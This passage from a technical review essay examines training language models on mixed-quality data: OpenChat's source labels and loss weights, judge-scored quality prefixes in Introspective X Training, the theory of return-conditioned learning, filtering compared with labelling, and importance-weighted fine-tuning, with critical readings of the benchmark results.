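For any values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the optimal policy under the GPT-4 tag is the distribution of GPT-4's answers. The original objective gives the same result, because if all of a source's answers earn the same reward, the policy can't raise its average reward by choosing among them and does best by avoiding the penalty. This is hard to see in the published loss because it omits $1/Z$, which would have made both weights 1. Taken strictly, the derivation supports the labels but not the weights.

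Weighting the loss by 1 on the GPT-4 conversations and by 0.1 on the GPT-3.5 conversations also doesn't change what a perfectly fitted model would do. A model that could fit the conversations under each tag independently would reach the same solution for each, whatever the weights.

The earlier example of nine identical bad answers and one good answer shows how labels and weights differ. If the bad answers are tagged GPT-3.5 and the good one GPT-4, a perfectly fitted model always gives the good answer under the GPT-4 tag. If the model is instead trained with the weights but no tags, the probability of the good answer rises from 0.1 to $1/(1 + 9\times 0.1)$, or about 0.53, so nearly half of its samples are still bad.

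With unlimited GPT-4 data, then, C-RLFT would have no advantage over training on that data alone. Any gain must come from the parameters that the two sources share. The six thousand GPT-4 conversations leave many kinds of question uncovered. A model trained on both sources might learn how to handle a subject from GPT-3.5's conversations, then answer in the way it has learned to associate with the GPT-4 tag. This is plausible, but it depends on how neural networks generalise, which the mathematics doesn't establish.

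### What the ablations found

Wang and colleagues measured what each component contributed by training versions of the model without the labels, the weights, or both. The scores are average win rates on three benchmarks, with a tie counted as half a win. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and uses text-davinci-003 as the opponent. MT-bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and Vicuna-bench has a different set of 80 questions. Both use GPT-3.5 as the opponent. The expert shares in the table follow from the conversation counts and weights.

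| Weights for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 conversations | Source labels | Expert share of total weight | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (plain SFT) | no | 9% | 52.7 |
| 1 and 0.1 | no | 48% | 60.5 |
| 1 and 1 | yes | 9% | 74.0 |
| 1 and 0.1 (C-RLFT) | yes | 48% | 77.3 |

Labels helped much more than weights. Adding weights to plain SFT raised the average by 7.8 points, while adding labels raised it by 21.3. The labels-only model did better even though GPT-3.5's conversations made up 91% of the total weight in its loss, compared with about half in the weights-only model's loss.

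All four versions use the full dataset, so comparing them doesn't test labelling against filtering. Some evidence comes from the project's first two releases, where the labelled model scored 4.1 points higher on AlpacaEval than the one fine-tuned only on GPT-4 conversations. However, the team had also changed its data cleaning and prompt format.

Compared with plain SFT, the labels raised the win rate on all three benchmarks, from 78.6% to 89.1% on AlpacaEval, from 33.1% to 52.8% on MT-bench and from 46.3% to 80.0% on Vicuna-bench. The plain SFT baseline does not seem to have been weak. It averaged 52.7%, close to the 54.4% for Vicuna v1.5, which its own developers fine-tuned from the same base model on about 125,000 ShareGPT conversations.

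The value of the weights is much less certain. Adding them to the labels raised the average by 3.3 points, but each average has a standard error of about 2 points, by a rough calculation from the number of test questions, and the table has no repeat runs. Wang and colleagues also released versions of the earlier LLaMA models trained with and without the weights. The weights raised AlpacaEval from 85.0 to 87.1 and MT-bench from 48.1 to 50.9 but lowered Vicuna-bench from 80.6 to 79.4, a mean gain of 1.2 points. They probably help a labelled model a little. The gains from labels over plain SFT, by contrast, are far too large for the choice of questions to explain.

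A direct comparison of labelling and filtering would have to account for the length of training. The full model went through its 70,000 conversations five times. A model trained for five passes on the GPT-4 conversations alone would take less than a tenth as many training steps, so it might score lower because it trained too little, not because it lacked the GPT-3.5 conversations. A fair test would vary the number of passes over the smaller set and report the best result.

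The team also tested the full method with less data by removing up to 40% of one source while keeping all of the other. Performance declined only modestly in both cases. It declined more when they cut GPT-4 conversations, even though they removed at most about 2,400 of these, compared with about 25,600 from GPT-3.5. Each expert conversation evidently contributed much more than a sub-optimal one. Because the team always kept at least 60% of each source, the experiment doesn't show how many GPT-3.5 conversations the method needs. A few thousand well-chosen ones might have brought most of the benefit, which would support the case for selecting data.

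### Does the model use the tag?

If the labels work as intended, changing the tag should change the answers. When Wang and colleagues gave the finished model the GPT-3.5 tag instead of the GPT-4 tag, its performance dropped substantially. Only the tag differed, so this is good evidence that the model had learned separate ways of answering rather than averaging its sources. The result doesn't show how those ways differ, because longer or more polished answers could raise a judge's score as well as more accurate ones could.

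They also compared the models' internal representations. For a sample of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 conversations, they averaged the last layer's activations over each conversation and projected the averages into two dimensions. The two sources were mixed together in the model trained with plain SFT but formed distinct groups in OpenChat. This adds little to the tag test. If the OpenChat inputs included the tags, as its prompt format requires, the text of the two groups already differed in every turn, so some separation was to be expected.

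The position of the tag mattered. The team tried putting it before both speakers' turns, before the assistant's turns only, and once at the start of the conversation. The first two placements worked about equally well, and the third did much worse. They think this is because an opening instruction tends to have less effect on a model as the conversation gets longer.

Wang and colleagues placed the tag once at the beginning in OpenChat 3.1 and in every turn in OpenChat 3.2, both of which are public. If the problem was that the model forgot the tag, repeating it should help only in longer conversations, and the scores roughly fit that prediction. On AlpacaEval, which consists of single prompts, the two versions scored 89.5% and 89.1%. On MT-bench, where each question has a follow-up, a judge model's average grade out of 10 rose from 6.65 to 7.01.

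### Comparisons with other models and exam questions

OpenChat averaged 77.3, the highest among the 13-billion-parameter open models that Wang and colleagues tested. Llama 2 Chat 13B, Meta's own chat version of the same base model, reached 74.4 after training on about 27,000 high-quality demonstrations and 2.9 million preference labels. WizardLM 13B v1.2 reached 74.3 with about 250,000 examples from GPT-3.5. OpenChat matched Meta's model without any preference data, a considerable achievement for what the European Open Source AI Index (2026) describes as a student team. WizardLM's score is also a reason not to read too much into the ablation, since it shows that demonstrations from GPT-3.5 alone could produce nearly the same score with different prompts. OpenChat was still well behind GPT-4, its expert source, which averaged 89.3.

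To check that the model hadn't just learned to write answers a judge would favour, the team tested it on AGIEval, a collection of multiple-choice questions from standardised exams. OpenChat averaged 36.4%, against 35.0% for the base model. These averages differ from the simple means of the eight scores (37.2% and 36.2%), probably because some exams have more questions than others.

| Exam | OpenChat 13B (%) | Llama 2 13B, base model (%) | Vicuna v1.5 13B (%) |
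|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 19.3 | 20.1 | 21.7 |
| LogiQA (logic, civil service) | 34.9 | 32.6 | 19.0 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 19.1 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 37.5 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 45.0 | 46.1 | 19.0 |
| SAT English, without the passage | 44.7 | 41.3 | 26.7 |
| SAT English | 66.0 | 65.5 | 28.2 |
| SAT mathematics | 30.9 | 29.1 | 24.5 |
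| Reported average | 36.4 | 35.0 | 20.7 |

OpenChat did better than its base model on five exams and worse on three. On AQuA-RAT and LSAT analytical reasoning, which offer five options per question, both models scored about as well as they would have by guessing. The results show that fine-tuning on ShareGPT did little harm to exam performance, but they are weak evidence that it added ability.

OpenChat looks better beside the other fine-tuned models, all of which fell below the base model. Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 Chat, which averaged 25.8%, may have lost some of its earlier knowledge. Vicuna scored 28.2% on SAT English, close to guessing, while its base model scored 65.5%. A simpler possible explanation for at least part of these drops is that the test matches the model's text against the correct option, so a conversational answer in an unexpected form can be marked wrong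 even if its content is right. If so, OpenChat's lead over the other chat models partly measures whether their answers were in a form the test could match, which is useful but different from generalisation.

### Judges, prompts and a walk around the world

The case for labels depends largely on benchmarks graded by language models. The official judge was GPT-4, which was also the source of the expert data. A model trained to imitate GPT-4 might get higher scores from GPT-4 without being more accurate or helpful, and labels that make the imitation closer would increase this advantage.

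To check whether GPT-4 was favouring its own style, Wang and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval comparison with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 as judges. The two judges' scores correlated strongly with each other (0.91) and somewhat less strongly with GPT-4's (0.79 and 0.73). OpenChat came first among the 13-billion-parameter open models under every judge, so its ranking is unlikely to be due only to GPT-4's preference for its own style. All three judges could still share a preference, such as one for long answers. The extra judges compared OpenChat with other developers' models but not with the versions in the ablation, so the measured gain from labels still depends on the official judge.

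How OpenChat compares with ChatGPT also depends on the scoring method. Wang and colleagues reported that OpenChat 3.2 had a 51.6% win rate against ChatGPT on MT-bench, which suggests that the two were about equal. When a judge graded the answers individually on the same benchmark, OpenChat 3.2 averaged 7.01 and ChatGPT 7.94. The team warned that a win rate above 50% doesn't necessarily make a model better than ChatGPT in all scenarios. In the paper, the 13B model won 57.5% of its comparisons with GPT-3.5, but its average grade was also lower than GPT-3.5's.

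One of the paper's own examples shows how a fluent answer can mislead human readers as well. Asked how long it would take to walk around the world, OpenChat assumed a distance of about 24,901 miles, a speed of 3 miles an hour, and no breaks or rest days, and answered nearly three years and three months. Wang and colleagues call this a reasonable estimate, but walking without a break at that speed would take about 346 days. OpenChat's figure fits only someone who walks about seven hours a day. OpenChat also claimed that a route along the equator is the shortest and one along the meridians the longest, which is backwards. Its estimate was still closer than Vicuna's, which was 1,900 years.

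The last problem is that the label may record more than the quality of the answers. ShareGPT users chose which model to talk to, so the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 conversations may also differ in their prompts. People who had access to GPT-4 may have used it for harder or more technical questions. In that case, the label would partly identify a kind of user, and training on the GPT-4 conversations alone would narrow the range of questions as well as reduce their number. The benefit of keeping the GPT-3.5 conversations might then come mostly from their prompts. A developer could get the same benefit by discarding GPT-3.5's answers and having GPT-4 answer those prompts instead, at some expense.

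Wang and colleagues partly concede this point. They write that sorting quality by source "may be overly simplistic" and suggest adjusting the reward to the quality of each example. This would also address the cancellation if answers with the same tag could earn different rewards. Later researchers have gone further by having a judge model write the labels. However, separating the effect of the prompts from that of the answers would require both models to answer the same questions.

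### Later releases

The Decoder's *OpenChat framework aims to optimize open-source language models* dates the project's next major model, OpenChat 3.5, to early November 2023. It has 7 billion parameters and starts from Mistral, a stronger base model for its size. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 61.6 on eight benchmarks, against 61.5 for the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. There were large differences on some benchmarks, with OpenChat ahead on programming (55.5 to 48.1 on HumanEval) and ChatGPT ahead on reasoning puzzles (70.1 to 63.5 on BBH with worked steps).

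These results can't isolate the effect of C-RLFT, though they are often taken as support for it. The training data had changed along with the base model and now included several public collections of mathematics and coding examples, which probably explain much of the rise on GSM8K from Mistral's 52.2% to 77.3%. The model card gives no comparison with ordinary SFT on the same data.

The team also seems to have gone back to some filtering. It describes the new data as high-quality, and the names of two subsets suggest that it kept only the GPT-4 part of ShareGPT and only the top-ranked replies from OpenAssistant. The tags, which had started as a stand-in for quality, now also marked the type of task. The default role names became "GPT4 Correct User" and "GPT4 Correct Assistant", and a separate pair beginning with "Code" switched the model to a coding mode. In the 3.5-1210 update, OpenChat offered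 one mode for coding and general tasks and another for mathematics.

Outsiders who wanted to reproduce the model lacked some of the details. In *Questions about details of dataset usage for reproducing the openchat_3.5*, posted on the model's discussion page, a reader asks how the team combined the additional datasets and what weight each should have. The paper assigns a weight of 1 to GPT-4 data and 0.1 to GPT-3.5 data, but this rule doesn't cover a collection of maths problems. The European Open Source AI Index describes the project's code as plentiful and fairly well organised but only partly documented, and calls the information about its dataset minimal.

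OpenChat 3.6, based on Meta's Llama 3 8B, came out in May 2024, and the index still listed it as the project's model in January 2026. Its model card, *Advancing Open-source Language Models with Mixed-Quality Data* (OpenChat, 2024), claims that it outperforms Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. The card also says Meta's model often fails to follow the format of the worked examples in the test prompts, so part of the lead may again reflect the form of the answers. Like the card for 3.5, it doesn't compare C-RLFT with plain SFT, so the 13-billion-parameter ablation remains the project's main evidence that labels improve on plain SFT.

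## Labels given by a judge model, from pretraining to fine-tuning

OpenChat gives all of GPT-4's answers the same label, whether they are good or bad, so a model that fits the labelled data perfectly can only reproduce GPT-4's usual mixture of the two. If a judge model scores each example instead, two answers from the same source can get different labels, and asking for the higher label should favour better answers.

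Let $s$ be the label and $p(y\mid x)$ the share of demonstrations for prompt $x$ that give answer $y$. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly fitted model asked for label $s$ gives answer $y$ with probability

$$p(y\mid x,s) = p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(s\mid x,y)}{p(s\mid x)}$$

The fraction is above 1 for answers that get the label more often than average. In the earlier example of nine bad answers and one good one, a perfect judge could therefore single out the good answer even if the same person wrote all ten.

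### Earlier scored labels

Like C-RLFT, the method comes from offline reinforcement learning. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on recordings of video games and simulated robots, with each action preceded by the total reward still to come in that episode. To get good performance, they gave the model a high total and had it generate the actions.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) did the same with text in *Quark*. They repeatedly sampled from GPT-2, sorted the samples into five groups by toxicity, and retrained the model with a marker for each group. They then generated text using the marker for the least toxic group. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 samples fell from 52% to 3.5%. SteerLM, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2023, used scores for attributes such as helpfulness and humour in chat fine-tuning.

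In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used labels in pretraining. They marked every sentence or line of code as good or bad with automatic scorers, then trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch. When they asked the models for good text, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

### A rubric and a choice of prefix

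*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, uses scored labels at every stage from pretraining to SFT, with models of 7.5 and 12 billion parameters. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scores each document from 1 to 5 on five axes: writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency. It then gives an overall score, which no formula connects to the other five, and writes a critique of one or two sentences.

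The team places one of two prefixes before each document, either a quality word ("low", "medium-low", "medium", "medium-high" or "high") or the critique. Training uses the ordinary loss. For a document $d$ with prefix $s$, the loss in pretraining splits into two parts:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(s,d) = -\log\pi_\theta(s) - \log\pi_\theta(d\mid s)$$

Minimising the first part of the loss teaches the model how common each prefix is, and minimising the second teaches it what documents with that prefix look like. Neither part gives good documents more weight than bad ones. For SFT, the team puts the prefix in the system message, which comes before the conversation, and leaves the prefix out of the loss.

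In the paper's sample annotations, the judge gave 5 for accuracy and 4 overall to a document that tries to simplify a fraction without knowing the denominator and concludes that the answer depends on the denominator. It gave only 3 overall to a correct, concise page on the converse and contrapositive of a statement, mainly because it judged the material elementary. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but these suggest that the label reflects how advanced and instructive a text looks at least as much as whether it is useful.

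To choose a prefix at test time, Cui and colleagues tried every quality word and reported the best result. For critiques, they searched through 50 candidates that a coding agent had compiled from the training annotations. They gave the ordinarily trained baseline the same options, plus no prefix, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. But they chose the prefixes using the benchmarks themselves, so the scores are probably somewhat higher than a user would get on new tasks.

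### Results with and without the label

The team trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on one pass of a reweighted version of Dolmino, a mix of about 106 billion tokens from the Olmo 3 project. They labelled only documents from one maths collection and one code collection. The average score over eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7. The largest gains were on GSM8K (35.8 to 50.2) and MATH (42.2 to 53.9), while the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 58.1 to 56.1.

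They also ran the experiment on a model that had already seen 95 billion tokens, and for this one they report the score under every label:

| Training, and label at test time | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 52.5 | 46.8 |
| Labelled training, no label | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| Labelled training, "low" | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
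| Labelled training, "medium-low" | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| Labelled training, "medium" | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| Labelled training, "medium-high" | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| Labelled training, "high" | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

Without a label, the model trained on labelled data only matches the baseline. The theory predicts this, since a model that averages over all its labels should behave like one trained on the unlabelled data. Labelled training let the team use a label to elicit the better behaviour the model had learned, so anyone who uses such a model has to keep supplying the label to get the benefit.

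The gains in the MBPP column have a different explanation. Even the label "low" raised the score by more than nine points, so the gain can't come from a request for quality. Only maths and code documents carried labels in this experiment, so any label may have led the model to write in the style of those collections.

The MBPP scores also come from a modified test. On the original version, the "high" label cut the score from 49.6 to 21.8 because the model gave its functions descriptive names that didn't match the ones in the test. It used the wrong name in 58.3% of answers. The team sensibly added the expected function header to the prompt, but the original result shows that a label can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

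Labelling the whole mix rather than only the maths and code gave almost the same average, 53.2. Most of the gain came from GSM8K, where the score rose to 68.5, probably because Dolmino contains the GSM8K training set. On the other seven tests, labelling everything gained 1.8 points over the baseline, while labelling only the maths and code gained 5.5. Cui and colleagues think the judge's scores are noisier on general web text. This matters for mixed chat datasets, which are closer in variety to web text than to a collection of maths solutions.

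Replacing the quality words with critiques raised the average from 53.1 to 55.7. The baseline, which had never trained on critiques, also rose from 46.8 to 49.6 when the team chose its prefix from the same 50 critiques. Labelled training was therefore about six points better with either kind of prefix. The team concludes that written feedback is more effective, but the extra 2.6 points may come entirely from having more prefixes to choose from.

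### Smaller gains in supervised fine-tuning

The team then fine-tuned the Dolmino models on three SFT datasets and averaged the scores over twelve benchmarks:

| SFT dataset | Without labels | With labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT | 36.5 | 37.7 | 1.2 |
| OpenThinker (reasoning) | 49.2 | 50.0 | 0.8 |
| SFT > 4k (long examples) | 43.7 | 45.4 | 1.7 |

All three gains are positive but much smaller than in pretraining. Cui and colleagues attribute this to earlier curation of the data, which had already removed much of the difference between good and bad examples. Another possible reason is that SFT itself teaches a model to answer in a consistent, competent style, leaving less for a label to improve.

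A single benchmark accounts for more than a third of the gain on each dataset. On General SFT it is IFEval, which rose from 47.5 to 52.7. On OpenThinker it is AIME 2024, which has very few problems. Coding scores on OpenThinker fell slightly, from 44.0 to 43.1.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of labelling demonstrations. The labelled SFT models started from the checkpoint that had trained on labelled Dolmino data, and the unlabelled ones from the checkpoint that had not. Some or all of the gain could have come from the earlier stage. Fine-tuning a single checkpoint with and without labels would have separated the effects of the two stages.

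The best evidence that SFT labels matter comes from a change in judging method. Most scores for the long examples fell into a narrow range, so the team had the judge compare examples in pairs, with seven comparisons per example, and told it to check whether the final answers were correct. A statistical model turned the wins and losses into a ranking, which the team divided into five labels. The average rose from 45.4 to 46.1. Better labels probably helped, though 0.7 points is a small gain for an experiment without repeated training runs.

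### Further training of strong models

Cui and colleagues present the method as useful late in pretraining too. They continued training a 12-billion-parameter model on either maths or code, starting from checkpoints at 12 trillion and 18 trillion tokens.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| plus unlabelled training | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
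| plus labelled training | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| plus unlabelled training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| plus labelled training | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

Training with labels beat ordinary training in seven of the eight comparisons. But at 18 trillion tokens, further training made the model worse at mathematics, though less so with labels. GSM8K fell from 92.1 to 78.3 without labels and to 87.5 with them, and MATH fell by 11.5 points without labels and 8.0 with them. The code results were mixed, with a large gain on HumanEval and a loss on MBPP.

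### Why the top label can disappoint

"High" was not the best label overall in the Dolmino experiment, and on code it could be much worse than the middle labels. When the team trained the 7.5-billion-parameter model on a code collection called SwallowCode, the model scored 44.8 on HumanEval with the "medium-low" label but only 36.0 with "high", about the same as with ordinary training. Only about 3.5% of the collection had the top label, and those documents tended to be narrow and formulaic. With "high", 11.7% of the model's answers on MBPP failed because of a bad import, often of a library missing from the test environment, compared with 4.1% with "medium-low".

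Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out conditions under which a request for a high score produces one:

- The requested total must occur often enough in the data. Its share, from every starting situation, is at least $\alpha$.
- Repeating an action in the same situation must have the same result, except with a small probability $\epsilon$.
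- During an episode, the target must fall by exactly the reward collected so far.

For episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, a perfectly fitted model then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f] - J \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

where $f$ is the total requested and $J$ is the average total achieved. Take a single step with $\epsilon = 0.01$. If a tenth of the data reached the requested score, the shortfall is at most 0.12. If only a hundredth did, the bound is 1.02, which guarantees nothing because no reward exceeds 1. When top scores are about as rare as accidents, many of them may be accidents.

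One of their counterexamples applies when there are nine bad answers for every good one. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers. Good answers correctly labeled "high" make up $0.1\times 0.9 = 0.09$ of the data, and bad answers mislabeled "high" make up $0.9\times 0.1 = 0.09$. A model that fits this data perfectly therefore gives a bad answer half the time when asked for "high". In the original example the randomness comes from the environment, but a judge's mistakes have the same effect.

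Asking a model for too high a reward can also make it favour gambles. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, while another gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A model asked for 1 always chooses the gamble and averages 0.1. Asking for 0.9 instead would fix this example. Choosing the label by experiment, as Cui and colleagues did, is therefore safer than assuming that the highest one is best.

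In long tasks, a score for a complete episode doesn't show which steps led to it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method can fail to join the good start of one episode to the good end of another, even with unlimited data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists this as "the central limitation" of the method. Short answers mostly avoid the problem because the whole answer can be treated as one action, as Lu and colleagues did. A long chain of reasoning with a single label looks more like a multi-step episode.

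### Labelling compared with filtering

A judge's mistakes affect filtering by its scores as well as labelling. As with OpenChat's tags, labelling can do better than filtering only if the weaker examples teach the model something it can use under the higher label. Brandfonbrener and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. A labelled model learns from the whole dataset instead of a filtered fraction, but it has a more complicated relationship to learn.

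Early comparisons did not clearly favour labels. On one set of simulated walking data, Chen and colleagues scored 74.0 with labels and 80.9 by imitating only the best 25% of the data. On a hopping task, labels scored slightly higher, at 67.6 against 65.9 for the best filter. The team concluded that filtering can match or beat other methods when data are plentiful, but finding the right fraction to keep required trials in the environment.

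Korbak and colleagues trained language models on labelled or filtered data, using the same number of tokens for each and repeating the documents kept by filtering where necessary. Labelling gave the best result on toxicity. Filtering did better than labelling at making Python code follow the standard style guide, and it was the only method that matched ordinary training on HumanEval when the model had 100 attempts per problem. But filtering did the most damage to coding ability when measured by how closely the model's outputs matched those of a much larger OpenAI model. HumanEval seems the more trustworthy of these conflicting measures because it runs the code. Reward weighting, which C-RLFT combines with labels, improved behaviour only slightly in these tests and reduced capability considerably.

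The 2026 comparison comes from an appendix to *Introspective X Training*. Cui and colleagues continued training the 7.5-billion-parameter model on the 5.9-billion-token Crane Math collection, using only data with the top label, the top two labels or the top three. They trained for one, two, four and eight passes and plotted the scores against total computation. Adding data with lower labels improved GSM8K and MATH scores throughout, by a margin that grew with training. With the top label alone, scores began to fall beyond roughly $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, while the other two versions kept improving.

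The team attributes this result to a shortage of good data, which led the model to overfit, meaning that it learned the particular documents too closely to keep improving on new problems. This is plausible, because $10^{21}$ operations can train a model of this size on at most about 22 billion tokens. That is nearly four times the entire collection, so the model had to train on the top tier repeatedly. The design also avoids a weakness in the evidence for OpenChat, because the team varied the number of passes over the data and the small set still did worse.

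The experiment supports keeping more of the data, but it supports using labels less strongly than the team claims. All three versions had labels, so it doesn't show how a filtered set would do without them, or whether adding the middle tiers without labels would have helped just as much. A developer could reasonably conclude that keeping only the best examples is a mistake when they are few and training is long. But even the broadest version left out the two lowest tiers, so the appendix offers no evidence for keeping the worst examples.

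Filtering has a clearer advantage over labeling when the aim is to remove a capability. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. It also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Labeling the unwanted text would be a poor substitute for removing it, because the model would still learn from that text and could use what it learned when a user asks for the unwanted label.

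## The case for weighting examples and tokens

Filtering gives each example a weight of one or zero. A developer who thinks a mediocre answer is useful for training, but less useful than an excellent one, can give it a weight in between. The weights multiply terms in the SFT loss, as in C-RLFT, but they can apply to single tokens as well as whole examples.

The weights can come from an outside judgement of quality. OpenChat does this crudely, giving each example a weight of 1 or 0.1 depending on its source. The weights can also come from the probabilities that the model assigns to the demonstrated tokens. These take almost no extra compute to obtain, but they measure how familiar a token is to the model rather than its quality.

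### Repetition and discriminators

The simplest way to weight an example is to repeat it, since a document that appears four times in a training mix has roughly the influence of one with a weight of four. Olmo 3 does this in pretraining and calls it quality-aware upsampling. The number of repetitions rises along a curve with the quality score, instead of being the same for every document above a cut-off. This makes better use of a graded score, but too much repetition leads a model to memorise the text.

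Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar idea for fine-tuning. They set several quality thresholds and count an example once for each threshold it passes. With three thresholds, the best examples count three times, and those that pass only the lowest threshold count once.

Both methods need a score for every example. Xu and colleagues (2022) developed an alternative for control tasks such as simulated robotics, where a developer often has a few demonstrations known to be expert and a large pile of unknown quality. They train a second network, a discriminator, to recognise expert behaviour, and use its output to weight the imitation loss. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) gives the discriminator's loss as

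$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{E}\left[-\log D\right] + \mathbb{E}_{U}\left[-\log(1-D)\right] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{E}\left[-\log(1-D)\right]$$

Here $E$ is the expert set, $U$ is the mixed set and $D$ is the discriminator's output, between 0 and 1. The first term trains it to give expert examples a high output. The second pushes down its output on the whole mixed set, which is unfair to the good examples in there, and the third term corrects for this. Setting the derivative to zero gives

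$$D^* = \frac{\eta\, p_E}{p_U}$$

where $p_E$ and $p_U$ are the frequencies of an example in the two sets. If $\eta$ is the true share of expert behaviour in the mixed set, $D^*$ is the probability that an example came from an expert. In the case of nine identical bad answers and one good one, with $\eta = 0.1$ and a separate expert set that contains only the good answer, $D^*$ is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the bad one.

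In practice, the discriminator also receives the policy's own log-probability as an input. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) points out that this removes the guarantee that the discriminator estimates the right quantity. In that paper's experiments, Xu and colleagues' method did well on only one of two kinds of mixed data, while the paper's own method did well on both. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) adds that a discriminator tends to become biased when mixed examples greatly outnumber expert ones, as they usually do.

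A more basic objection is that resemblance to the expert set is not the same as quality. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues that such weights waste good demonstrations that lie outside the expert's range. With chat data, a discriminator trained on GPT-4's answers could learn to recognise their length and layout, then give a low weight to a volunteer's correct but terse answer. Known failures might help make the weights more accurate. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adds a second discriminator, trained on bad demonstrations, and subtracts its output from the first one's. All of these papers study control tasks, so their evidence applies to language models only by analogy.

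### Fine-tuning as a lower bound

The theoretical case for weighting starts from a link between SFT and reinforcement learning. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if an answer passes a quality filter and 0 if it fails. A reinforcement learner would maximise $J(\theta)$, the probability that the model's own answers pass. The developer has only answers drawn from some reference distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so $J$ has to be rewritten as an average over those:

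$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right]$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[R(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is, up to a constant factor, the average log-probability of the answers that passed, which is what SFT on filtered data maximises. SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the model's success rate. Failed answers get zero weight rather than negative weight because, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains, leaving them out keeps the objective bounded above and training stable. With negative weights, a model could increase the objective without limit by making failed answers ever less likely.

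The lower bound is exact only where the ratio is 1. If training makes a good answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference, the true ratio is 10 but the bound is only $1+\ln 10$, about 3.3. The bound gets looser as the model moves away from the reference, so further gains in the SFT objective become less informative about success.

Qin and Springenberg tighten it with an auxiliary distribution $q$, which they are free to choose:

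$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] + \text{constant}$$

If $q$ equals the current model, the full bound equals $J$ at that point and its gradient is the reinforcement learning gradient. But this choice makes training unstable, because the ratio for a whole answer is a product of hundreds of token ratios and can become enormous. Importance-weighted SFT therefore uses a slightly outdated copy of the model as $q$ and limits how extreme the weights can get.

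Their toy example has two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right one always does. A reference policy pulls each equally often, so the successful pulls include two rights for every left. SFT on these successes produces a policy that pulls right two-thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. Importance weighting gives the right-lever examples more weight because the current policy already prefers that lever. If the model fits the weighted data fully at each round, the odds of pulling right rise from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1, and the policy approaches always pulling right.

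Dividing by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is essential here. If the reference had pulled left 80% of the time, the successes would contain more lefts than rights, and without the division the method would amplify the mistaken preference for left. For their language experiment, Qin and Springenberg had no access to the weights of Gemini, which they name as the source of the demonstrations. They used the model they were about to fine-tune in place of the reference, so the correction was approximate at best.

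### Scored robots and curated mathematics

Qin and Springenberg did test weighting on data of mixed quality, but with simulated robots. On three walking and hopping tasks, with recordings taken from a reinforcement learning run, the average scores were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| All recordings, equally weighted | 26.9 |
| Best tenth only | 59.7 |
| All recordings, then best tenth (SFT) | 57.6 |
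| The same, with better recordings counted more often | 63.5 |
| The same, with importance weights as well | 67.2 |
| CQL, an offline reinforcement learning method | 72.6 |

Discarding the worst 90% brought most of the improvement, and weighting within the best 10% added a smaller but useful amount. On recordings from expert policies, all three versions of fine-tuning averaged about 104, as expected if the best 10% was uniformly good.

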